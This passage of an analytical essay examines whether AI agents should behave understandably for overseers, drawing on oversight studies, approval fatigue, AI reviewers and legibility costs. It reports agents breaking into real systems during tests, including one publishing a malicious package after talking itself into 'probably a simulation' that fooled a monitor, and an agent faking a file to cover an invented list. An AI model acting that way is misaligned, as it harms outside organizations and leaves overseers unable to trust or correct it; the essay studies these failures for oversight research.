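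An image classifier can be reliable enough on ordinary pictures, including kinds it never saw in training, even though it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way people do. Someone can alter a picture so that the classifier mislabels it when no person would. Carlsmith suspects that recognizing a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, and that rejecting rogue actions is more like recognizing a cat.

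Joe Carlsmith also imagines two AIs, one that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two AIs will behave differently in some situations, but these may never arise, or the difference may be harmless. Two honest people may also disagree about odd cases without either being dishonest. A safe AI doesn't have to be completely obedient either. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that it could refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector would, without resisting retraining or shutdown.

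Limits and motives support each other in this argument. Carlsmith calls restrictions on what an AI could do "option control", and the fewer rogue options an agent has, the less people have to rely on its motives. But an agent pursuing a long-term goal might find a harmful route that none of its prohibitions covers. It can also give a prohibition so little weight that it overrides it, or so much that it becomes useless. Carlsmith also admits that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and calls having to rely on them "extremely scary". Part of the hope is that moderately capable AI systems can help researchers find a better approach before anyone builds much more powerful ones.

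Those who favour a requirement can ask how anyone would know that an agent reliably rejects rogue options. Carlsmith's own plan starts with accurately evaluating whether an AI follows instructions when it can't go rogue, which is easier if people can tell what the AI is doing. The argument also concerns catastrophes more than everyday mistakes. Changing a retention setting isn't rogue behaviour, and an agent with good motives might do it because nobody told it about the contracts.

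### Whether anyone could anticipate a general agent

Another objection is that such a requirement would be impossible to meet. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that a generally intelligent agent's behaviour emerges from its interaction with a very complex environment, so nobody can anticipate all the situations it will meet or predict whether it will behave acceptably in them. Its values may also change as it learns. The abilities that make it useful, such as autonomy and creativity, would also allow it to deceive or disobey, so Minai expects a trade-off between those abilities and qualities such as obedience and transparency.

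Minai proposes a more modest standard, bounded alignment, which requires an agent's behaviour to be almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. An agent that behaves acceptably in 99.9% of its runs would still do something unacceptable about every three days if it ran 300 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are, since misplacing a file usually does less harm than deleting a contract.

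If Minai is right, agents can't meet a rule that people must be able to foresee everything an agent does, but a weaker rule is still possible. The law can require drivers to signal before they turn, even though nobody can predict where every driver will go. An agent might similarly have to announce any action that permanently removes data, even if nobody could have predicted that action before the announcement. Minai's first recommendation is to design agents so that they and humans can understand each other's minds well enough to communicate and cooperate, which is closer to requiring understandable behaviour than to arguing against it.

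The objection also applies to results and limits. Whoever writes a specification or a set of permissions has to foresee what could go wrong, and Minai doubts monitoring and built-in verifiers for the same reason. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Monitoring can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only if whoever is monitoring can recognize them.

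## Whether people can use what they are shown

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often people recognize a problem in an agent's work. Their results matter for any requirement that relies on overseers, because understandable behaviour and readable records make an agent safer only if somebody looks, notices what is wrong, and can still do something about it.

### What developers read and skip

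Software developers should be among the best overseers of an agent, since they can read and test code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

They did much of their oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, agreeing a plan with the agent, and splitting large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. One said of the agent's steps, "I don't care what it does in between". Afterwards they reviewed the output, some very closely. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent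 "run wild" on a demo.

The developers found reviewing hard because they had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written. An agent that fixed one problem might also change something else, so they had to review everything again. They coped with four shortcuts:

- taking the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did;
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
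- skimming the output, reasoning and summaries for anything odd;
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The last of these is the most worrying, because people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

Interviews can't establish how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks, so they may have had little reason to watch the agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues present the shortcuts as sensible ways to cope with too much reading. That seems fair, but whether the shortcuts are safe depends on which errors they miss.

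### How many errors people catch

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

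The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, and each percentage comes from only 23 judgments, so the ranking is uncertain. But people who missed an error often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart, which had the lowest detection rate, showed that process most clearly.

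For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this with the original display. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Judging from the published accuracy figures, however, they caught 13 of 24 errors with either display. The main effect of the new display was to make people more confident. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display. The new display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent reported meeting, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in catching errors, and people were free to search the web and redo the task themselves,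 which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

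In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, checks aimed at the task's own risks produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those the person didn't realize what the evidence meant. The code was on the screen the whole time, so the difficulty was mostly knowing what to look for.

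Skill and feedback both seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their first solutions did. An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single faultless task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the last result suggestive, since those 11 cases came from only six people.

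*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is more encouraging about supervision. It studied manipulative website designs, such as defaults and hidden terms that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. Some avoided a manipulation without identifying it, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on understanding. But supervising took more mental effort, narrowed people's attention and left them feeling less in control.

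None of these experiments compared an agent that took an expected route with one that took a surprising route to the same result, so they are stronger evidence against relying on summaries and records than against requiring understandable behaviour. Researchers could test the difference directly by planting the same mistake in two versions of the storage job, one that moves the 40,000 old files by familiar steps and one that uses a script, and counting how many finance managers notice it in each.

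### Approval prompts

An approval prompt stops an agent until a person agrees to its next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's coding agent asked by default before every file write and terminal command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

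If one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who studies each one finds nothing wrong 999 times. Clicking "approve" without reading saves her time at every prompt and does no harm until the dangerous one arrives.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

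Anthropic published these numbers to justify letting the AI reviewer replace most prompts, and the testers had no files of their own at stake. People might check more carefully when their own work is at risk. But real users start a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in a mode that skips prompts altogether.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may reject many of these because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found a mistake. But people evidently engage with plans in a way they don't with single commands, which is a good reason to group actions together.

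### How long reading takes

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so four people could keep up if they did nothing else. Many users also run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions going and checks in when he needs to. If he ran four sessions at this speed and reviewed every action, he would have 1.5 seconds for each.

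If the agent instead groups its 600 actions into 12 plans of 50, and each plan takes two minutes to read, the reading time falls to 24 minutes an hour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend a similar approach for finished work, called batch review. The agent completes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together so that a person can judge related actions side by side. Like the ledger in OpenAI's 2023 proposals, batch review comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

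A plan saves time by leaving out how the agent will carry out each step. The storage agent might propose to "archive all files that nobody has used for three years", and the finance manager would reasonably agree. But if the script goes by the date a file was last changed, it will also archive a contract template that the legal department opens every week but never edits. She couldn't find this mistake by reading the plan, because the plan leaves out which date the script uses.

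Plans also leave out what the agent does when something goes wrong. In an example from inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the AI reviewer blocked it. A person who had approved the original upload would have had no warning, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

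### What an overseer needs

An overseer can lack more than time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and sets out five conditions for it. Three concern monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The other two concern intervention: she has to be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and a workable action has to exist.

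If the storage agent changes the retention setting, the finance manager has to spot the change among hundreds of log entries, know what it does, have permission to reverse it, and do so before day 30. If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. If understandable behaviour made the information always available and impossible to misread, that figure would rise to 51%, and the remaining failures would be due to attention, authority and timing.

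Gaube and colleagues warn that transparency and explanations don't guarantee understanding, that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that employers may reward quick acceptance. Badly designed oversight can leave someone responsible for harm she had no power to prevent. When several AI systems interact, overseeing them in real time may not be feasible, so the framework adds slower kinds of oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts.

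Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers also get worse with time. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. People who hand their work to an agent gradually lose the skill to judge that work, and they approve it more readily. If developers then train agents on those approvals as if they were evidence of good work, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

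Their remedies include planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, and rotating staff. They also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and they would bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to take actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that using an explanation takes attention and judgment, which they expect to decline.

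The claim about fatigue is well supported, since Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It comes largely from other kinds of automation, from chatbots and from people's own reports, and the training loop is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence on agents comes from the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. In the programming experiment, people with more experience of agents fixed about as many defects as people with less, which gives no sign of a rapid decline in skill. But better programmers fixed more, so if using agents does erode skill, oversight will probably suffer.

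### Plain reasoning that nobody read

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide what they did. They described much of it in plain English as they worked.

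Claude Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. At action 81, the model wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading its planned package to the real PyPI, the public registry of Python software, would be an attack and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It took more than another 1,300 actions to get an account and publish the malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

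The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If the model's actions were evenly spaced, someone reading along would have had at least seven hours between the remark about the real internet and the upload. With Claude Opus 4.7, on the same assumption, they would have had only between 6 and 21 minutes. At action 1,820 of 2,074, it noted that it had reached a real website, and 21 actions later it began downloading every user's email address.

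Nobody was reading the records as the incidents happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the earliest of the first three cases the company found dated from April. Anthropic started looking on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and had found all three by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed some of the records.

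The readable reasoning still helped Anthropic study what had gone wrong and design new tests for it, but this didn't help the organizations at the time. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner, but people couldn't have done that unaided. The first search covered 141,006 runs, and at an hour each, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read them.

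Two details support the view that agents should be judged by results and limits. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. PyPI's own security systems also removed the malicious package within about an hour, without access to the model's reasoning.

### AI reviewers as readers

AI systems can do the reading if people can't. In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, the human testers stopped six. Together they would have caught just under 90% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the AI reviewer alone. AI systems can also read far more than people can. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

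AI reviewers have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The company's live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably, and the reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company built both. One developer in the interviews gave two different agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed, but this doesn't catch mistakes that both tend to make.

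If agents' behaviour has to be understandable only so that dangerous actions can be stopped, making it understandable to another model may work quite well, and on Anthropic's figures better than making it understandable to a tired person. But people also want to follow what an agent does so they can judge whether it is doing what they want. In the aquarium task, the right answer depended on whether the family lived in Washington State and which days they would visit, and the agent had assumed they weren't residents. Some people changed their goals after seeing partial results. An AI reviewer can compare the agent's work with the request, but it can't know a preference that the user hasn't mentioned or formed yet.

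The other difficulty is that somebody has to check the reviewer. If the agent's records made sense only to other models, the finance manager would have to trust two systems instead of one, and she couldn't tell whether the reviewer had allowed an action because of a bad argument. A rule could let AI systems do most of the reading and still require that people be able to read the same material. Her company could then test the reviewer by planting dangerous actions, and have staff read a random sample of what it allowed. Reading 1% of the agent's 600 actions takes two minutes an hour but gives staff only a 1% chance of seeing any particular mistake.

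## What understandable behaviour costs in performance

The legibility cost is the performance, speed or money someone gives up to keep an agent understandable. It depends on how the agent's behaviour has to change. A company could make its agent click through screens as an employee would, or keep its choices close to those people usually make. A developer could train a model to give answers that are easy to check, or to reason in readable words. The measured losses range from a running time several times as long to almost nothing, and in a few cases the more understandable agent did better.

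### Clicking or writing code

A storage agent that moves 40,000 files one at a time needs 22 hours for a job that a script could finish far sooner. Working like a person takes longer because it involves more steps, but the difference is usually smaller in office work, most of which is less repetitive. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent can often finish a complex job with a single request to another program, whereas an agent that works through the screen has to open menus, type text and press buttons to get the same result.

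Three groups measured the difference. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks with programs that check the results, compares the two methods on 343 tasks that an agent can do either way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran 440 tasks in 18 applications, but limited the command-line agents to a prepared set of commands for each application and barred them from changing files with their own scripts. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built an agent that works mainly in code and calls on a clicking assistant only when it has to, and tested it on 108 long desktop tasks.

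| Study | Through the screen | Through commands or code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *OpenComputer*, same model in both | 73.0% success, 622 seconds a task | 67.2% success, 141 seconds a task |
| Zhou and colleagues, best agent of each kind | 59.1% success, 456 seconds a task | 48.2% success, 188 seconds a task |
| Yang and colleagues, same model in both | 20.6% success, about $72 a task | 26.9% success, about $7.80 a task |

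In the first comparison, clicking took 4.4 times as long as using commands but succeeded slightly more often. If failed attempts count towards the time, each success took about 14 minutes with clicking and 3.5 minutes with commands.

The low success rate of the command-line agents in the second study is mostly due to missing commands. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the gap was even wider, at 59.1% for clicking and 24.3% for commands. But the prepared commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks on the final result. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the command sets, the best command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. The repairs used information from the checking programs, so 69.3% is an upper limit rather than a fair score. Still, a general agent can normally write a command it lacks, which these agents weren't allowed to do.

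The costs in the third study work out at about $350 per success for clicking and $29 for code. This comparison needs caution because the $72 comes from another paper, and the code-based agent also had a separate checker and a better way to manage its memory. Working in code probably explains a good part of the gain, because when Yang and colleagues let the main agent click for itself, its average score with partial credit fell from 61.6% to 51.3%. But with code alone, without the clicking assistant that the full system used on 28 of the 108 tasks, the agent scored 45.9%, below the 54.8% of the agent that only clicked. *MCPWorld* (2025) had already found that a mixture worked best. Agents that could both click and call tools had a 75.1% success rate, compared with 70.7% for clicking only and 53.2% for tool calls only.

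By November 2026, agents using a screen and agents using text commands had similar success rates in at least some settings. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or text commands for four kinds of task, such as finding its way through a simulated building and picking out objects in a video. The scores were within four points of each other, and the model did better with the screen in two of the four. They expect strong agents to do equally well either way, "although efficiency may differ". Requiring agents to click would therefore mostly make them slower and more expensive.

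An overseer would get less in return than it seems. Zhu and Cai note that the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and states of the software that the screen doesn't show. A spreadsheet cell can display the same total whether it contains a formula or a number the agent typed in. *OpenComputer* describes a test in which people judged 120 finished runs. An AI judge that read the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots agreed with their verdicts on 95 runs, while a program that inspected the software's final state agreed on 113. Some serious mistakes barely change what the screen shows, such as typing two entries into one cell instead of two neighbouring ones.

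For an operator who can check results with a program, clicking is slower and produces weaker evidence. Zhu and Cai recommend structured requests where possible and clicking as a fallback, with the same rules and records for both. Clicking makes more sense when the overseer is a finance manager who can't read code and the job is rare and important. In the *OpenComputer* comparison, clicking added eight minutes per task. That hardly matters for one large payment a month, but at 300 runs a day it adds 40 hours of running time daily.

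### Staying close to human choices

An agent can work quickly and still be fairly predictable if it tends to choose what a person would choose. The usual way to build this in is to subtract a penalty from the value the agent expects to achieve:

score = expected value − λ × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices are from human ones. If h(a) is the probability that a person would take action a, and p(a) is the probability that the agent takes it, then D is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ h(a)) over all actions. It is 0 if the agent chooses exactly as people do. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from human choices.

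At the best possible score, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. That requires Q(a) − λ × ln(p(a) ÷ h(a)) to be the same for every action it might take, where Q(a) is the action's value. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. The odds of the agent choosing B are (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × exp(1 ÷ λ), so it picks B 23% of the time when λ is 1 and 94% of the time when λ is 0.2.

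People who choose this way get an average value of 1.1. The agent gets 1.23 with λ at 1 and 1.94 with λ at 0.2, while an agent with no penalty always picks B and gets 2. The agent loses 38% of the achievable value under the stronger penalty and 3% under the weaker one. But under the weaker penalty it nearly always picks B, which people seldom do, so someone who expected it to choose as people do would still usually be wrong.

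The formula penalises rare choices fairly lightly. Suppose people would archive the old files half the time, and would think of replacing duplicate attachments with links one time in 10,000. The agent becomes as likely to use links as to archive once links are worth 8.5λ more than archiving (λ × ln 5,000). But if people would never take an action, h(a) is 0 and the agent never takes it either, however much it is worth, which still rules out the most original plans.

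### When human-like play was also stronger

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea in several games. In chess and Go, the researchers took models that imitate human players and added a search program that looks ahead but keeps its choices close to the imitation model's. The chess model for players rated around 1900 predicted their moves 53.2% of the time on its own and 54.3% with some search. At some settings, the combined program won more than 90% of its games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better than that model did.

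This is less surprising given that good players look ahead too, so a model that only imitates their moves misses part of how they choose them. The opponent was the imitation model rather than one of the strongest chess programs, which beat the best human players with moves that people often find hard to understand. The result shows that a weak human-like player can improve without becoming less human-like, but it doesn't show that the best player would lose nothing by imitating people.

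In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but also need each other's help. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which players can't talk. A mild penalty for departing from human play raised the agent's score by about 5% compared with the same kind of search without a penalty, and the agent also predicted human moves about 6% better. With a stronger penalty, the agent predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much.

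In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then entered two such agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all playing anonymously. Among participants who played more than two games, the two agents had the highest average scores.

A chess agent has one opponent, who gains whatever the agent loses, so it doesn't matter if the opponent finds a move strange. Diplomacy players have to cooperate, and people use only a few of the many conventions that would work for this. An earlier agent that had learned only by playing against itself was better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full game it did badly with anyone except copies of itself.

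Staying close to human choices should therefore help when the result depends on how people respond. It may also help when the agent's own estimates of value are poor and people's habits contain information it lacks. Neither condition applies when a storage agent reorganizes a private archive that only it uses, so penalizing it for departing from human choices probably just lowers its performance. But if it reorganizes a folder that the legal department uses every day, the new arrangement is worth little unless people can find their contracts.

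The Diplomacy results give only limited support for a requirement. The agents of Bakhtin and colleagues assumed that other players would stick closely to human conventions, but chose their own moves with a smaller penalty for departing from them. They benefited from predicting people, which doesn't require being equally predictable. Both teams also measured how well an agent's choices matched human moves, but not whether the human players understood what it was doing.

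### Answers that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used school mathematics problems to measure how much performance a model loses when its answers are made easier to check. They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Their method is a game between a larger model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier, which has to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, but they must be correct if it was told to be helpful and wrong if it was told to be sneaky.

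The training goes in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns from earlier provers' solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier. Ideally, the helpful prover ends up writing only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every wrong solution, even one written to deceive it, but real models only partly achieve this.

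When the researchers trained a model purely for correct answers, people with limited time found its solutions hard to assess. As the game went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only another model checked them during training, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover from the game solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

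Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in performance by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the finished solution so that a verifier can check it, and has to keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model that they trained in roughly the older way was right 22.3% of the time.

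The comparison with the older method probably overstates the new method's advantage. A drop from 57% to 22% is much steeper than the one at OpenAI, and Kim and Lee suggest that this may be partly because their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Their models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The experiment does show that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, because it came at least partly from training one model in both skills at once.

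An agent could work the same way. One model would plan the storage job without having to make the plan understandable, and another would translate it so that the finance manager could check it before anything ran. This would add an extra model call and some delay, but it wouldn't make the plan worse. In this experiment, though, a translation counts as faithful if it reaches the same answer, and its steps may be quite different. That is fine for a mathematics problem, where any valid proof will do, but an agent's steps have effects of their own, so the translator would have to preserve every action as well as the final result.

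### Readable reasoning

Readable reasoning can cost money even if nobody changes how a model reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall, so a company that chooses it pays more for the same ability.

Making a model's reasoning easier to read can lower its performance. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. For the next version, R1, the company added a reward for sticking to one language and found that this lowered performance. The loss was small, but reasoning in a single language is a modest standard of readability.

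In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government published in August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a general conflict between legibility and capability. They argue that training models to perform well as agents may favour the most efficient form of reasoning, whether or not people can read it. They cite the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which tended to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance, according to the company's own safety document.

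Reid and colleagues don't quantify this trade-off, which is harder to measure than the others. To measure how much readable reasoning reduces a leading model's performance, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it also differs in many other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of readability.

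The same uncertainty applies to reasoning without words. A rule against recurrent depth, in which a model loops text through its layers before writing anything, would make the model write out more of its reasoning, which takes time, or give up on some problems. OpenAI's account of its current models suggests that the company hasn't yet moved far towards wordless reasoning. If a design that reasons mostly in numbers turned out to be far better, staying with words could mean giving up much more performance, and a promise to keep reasoning readable would be harder to honour.

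### Messages between agents

Agents that work together can also save time by shortening their messages, as people do. An accounts team that started with "please archive all files older than three years" might soon write "usual clean-up, 3y". Reid and colleagues expect agents to drift towards formats that people can't read without special tools, either because short messages are efficient or because a phrase that worked once becomes a habit. Agents can drift this way without intending to hide anything.

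If ten agents exchange 1,000 messages a day and a private shorthand cuts each message from 200 words to 20, the agents write 180,000 fewer words a day and read at least 180,000 fewer. But a person who wants to check a message has to learn the shorthand, which may have changed by the next month. If the agents belong to different companies and meet on the open internet, nobody is responsible for keeping their messages readable.

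Reid and colleagues suggest giving each message a readable header that lists the goal, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. The agents could keep their shorthand for the rest. That would preserve much of the saving and let reviewers follow who asked whom for what without decoding the messages. But a header can misdescribe the message it is attached to. Alternatively, a separate program could paraphrase each message before it arrives, which removes many hidden signals but not all. This adds a model call to every message, so for the ten agents it would probably more than cancel the saving from the shorthand.

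### Where understandability improves results

When agents hand work to each other, the more readable format is often also the more reliable one. A wrong result can look acceptable in more ways in free text than in a form with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues count such forms among the most effective ways to stop errors from spreading. In a study they cite, Barrak examined a chain of agents in which one plans, one carries out the plan and one criticizes the result. A flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A plan that a person or another program can check before work begins is therefore worth some delay.

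The report also gives an example of what can happen without clear records. In mid-2025, several agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no such list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, and each lost more than eight hours of working time, even though people repeatedly told them the list wasn't real.

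All of this happened in plain English, so readable messages were not enough. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, would have distinguished it from a real list. Such a label adds almost no overhead, and the agents needed it as much as the people did.

Debugging is similar. A terminal agent uses error messages and test results to decide what to do next, and a person investigating a failure needs the same material, so the agent's own work already produces most of the record. But the agent and the person don't always need the same amount of detail. In one experiment that Bin and colleagues describe, compressing the output before the agent read it saved text and made the agent more accurate. The harness could give the agent the short version and keep the full one for people, which would take some extra storage.

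These benefits go mainly to whoever runs the agents. Companies that use structured handovers have fewer failed jobs, and good logs help them fix bugs sooner, so they don't need a law to make them adopt either practice.

### Paying the cost alone

Competition discourages understandable behaviour when the developer bears the cost and others get the benefit. Suppose readable reasoning adds 10% to the running cost of a storage agent. If only one of two rival developers pays for it, a finance manager who compares prices and results will choose the cheaper agent. She would see no other difference until something went wrong, and the loss might then fall on a colleague in the legal department who had no say in the purchase. If both developers pay, their prices rise together and neither loses customers to the other.

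Reid and colleagues describe protecting readable reasoning as a collective action problem that involves both the companies that train models and those that build agents with them. Suleyman responds to the same problem by calling for companies and governments to coordinate.

The pressure depends on how much performance is lost. A developer can probably accept the slight loss that DeepSeek reported, or use a translator that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. Few could sell an agent that takes four times as long as its competitors, unless customers valued being able to understand it. A requirement would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covered, but a developer elsewhere could still offer a faster agent.

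## Whether understandable behaviour can mislead

An overseer can follow an agent easily and still be wrong about it. Suppose the storage agent picks Supplier A for the archive, but would have picked Supplier B if it hadn't read an advertisement for A in one of the old files. When the finance manager asks about the choice a week later, the agent may make up a reason, such as a lower price. Its chain of thought at the time may also have been misleading, if it compared prices and never mentioned the advertisement. Its actions can mislead even an overseer who never reads its reasoning. An agent that creates a folder named "archive" looks as if it will archive the files, but it could still delete them.

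Instead of asking the agent to explain its actions afterwards, the company could rely on its chain of thought, but that helps only if the chain of thought is accurate. If the company relied on the agent's actions alone, it would still have to guess the goal behind them.

### Reasons made up afterwards

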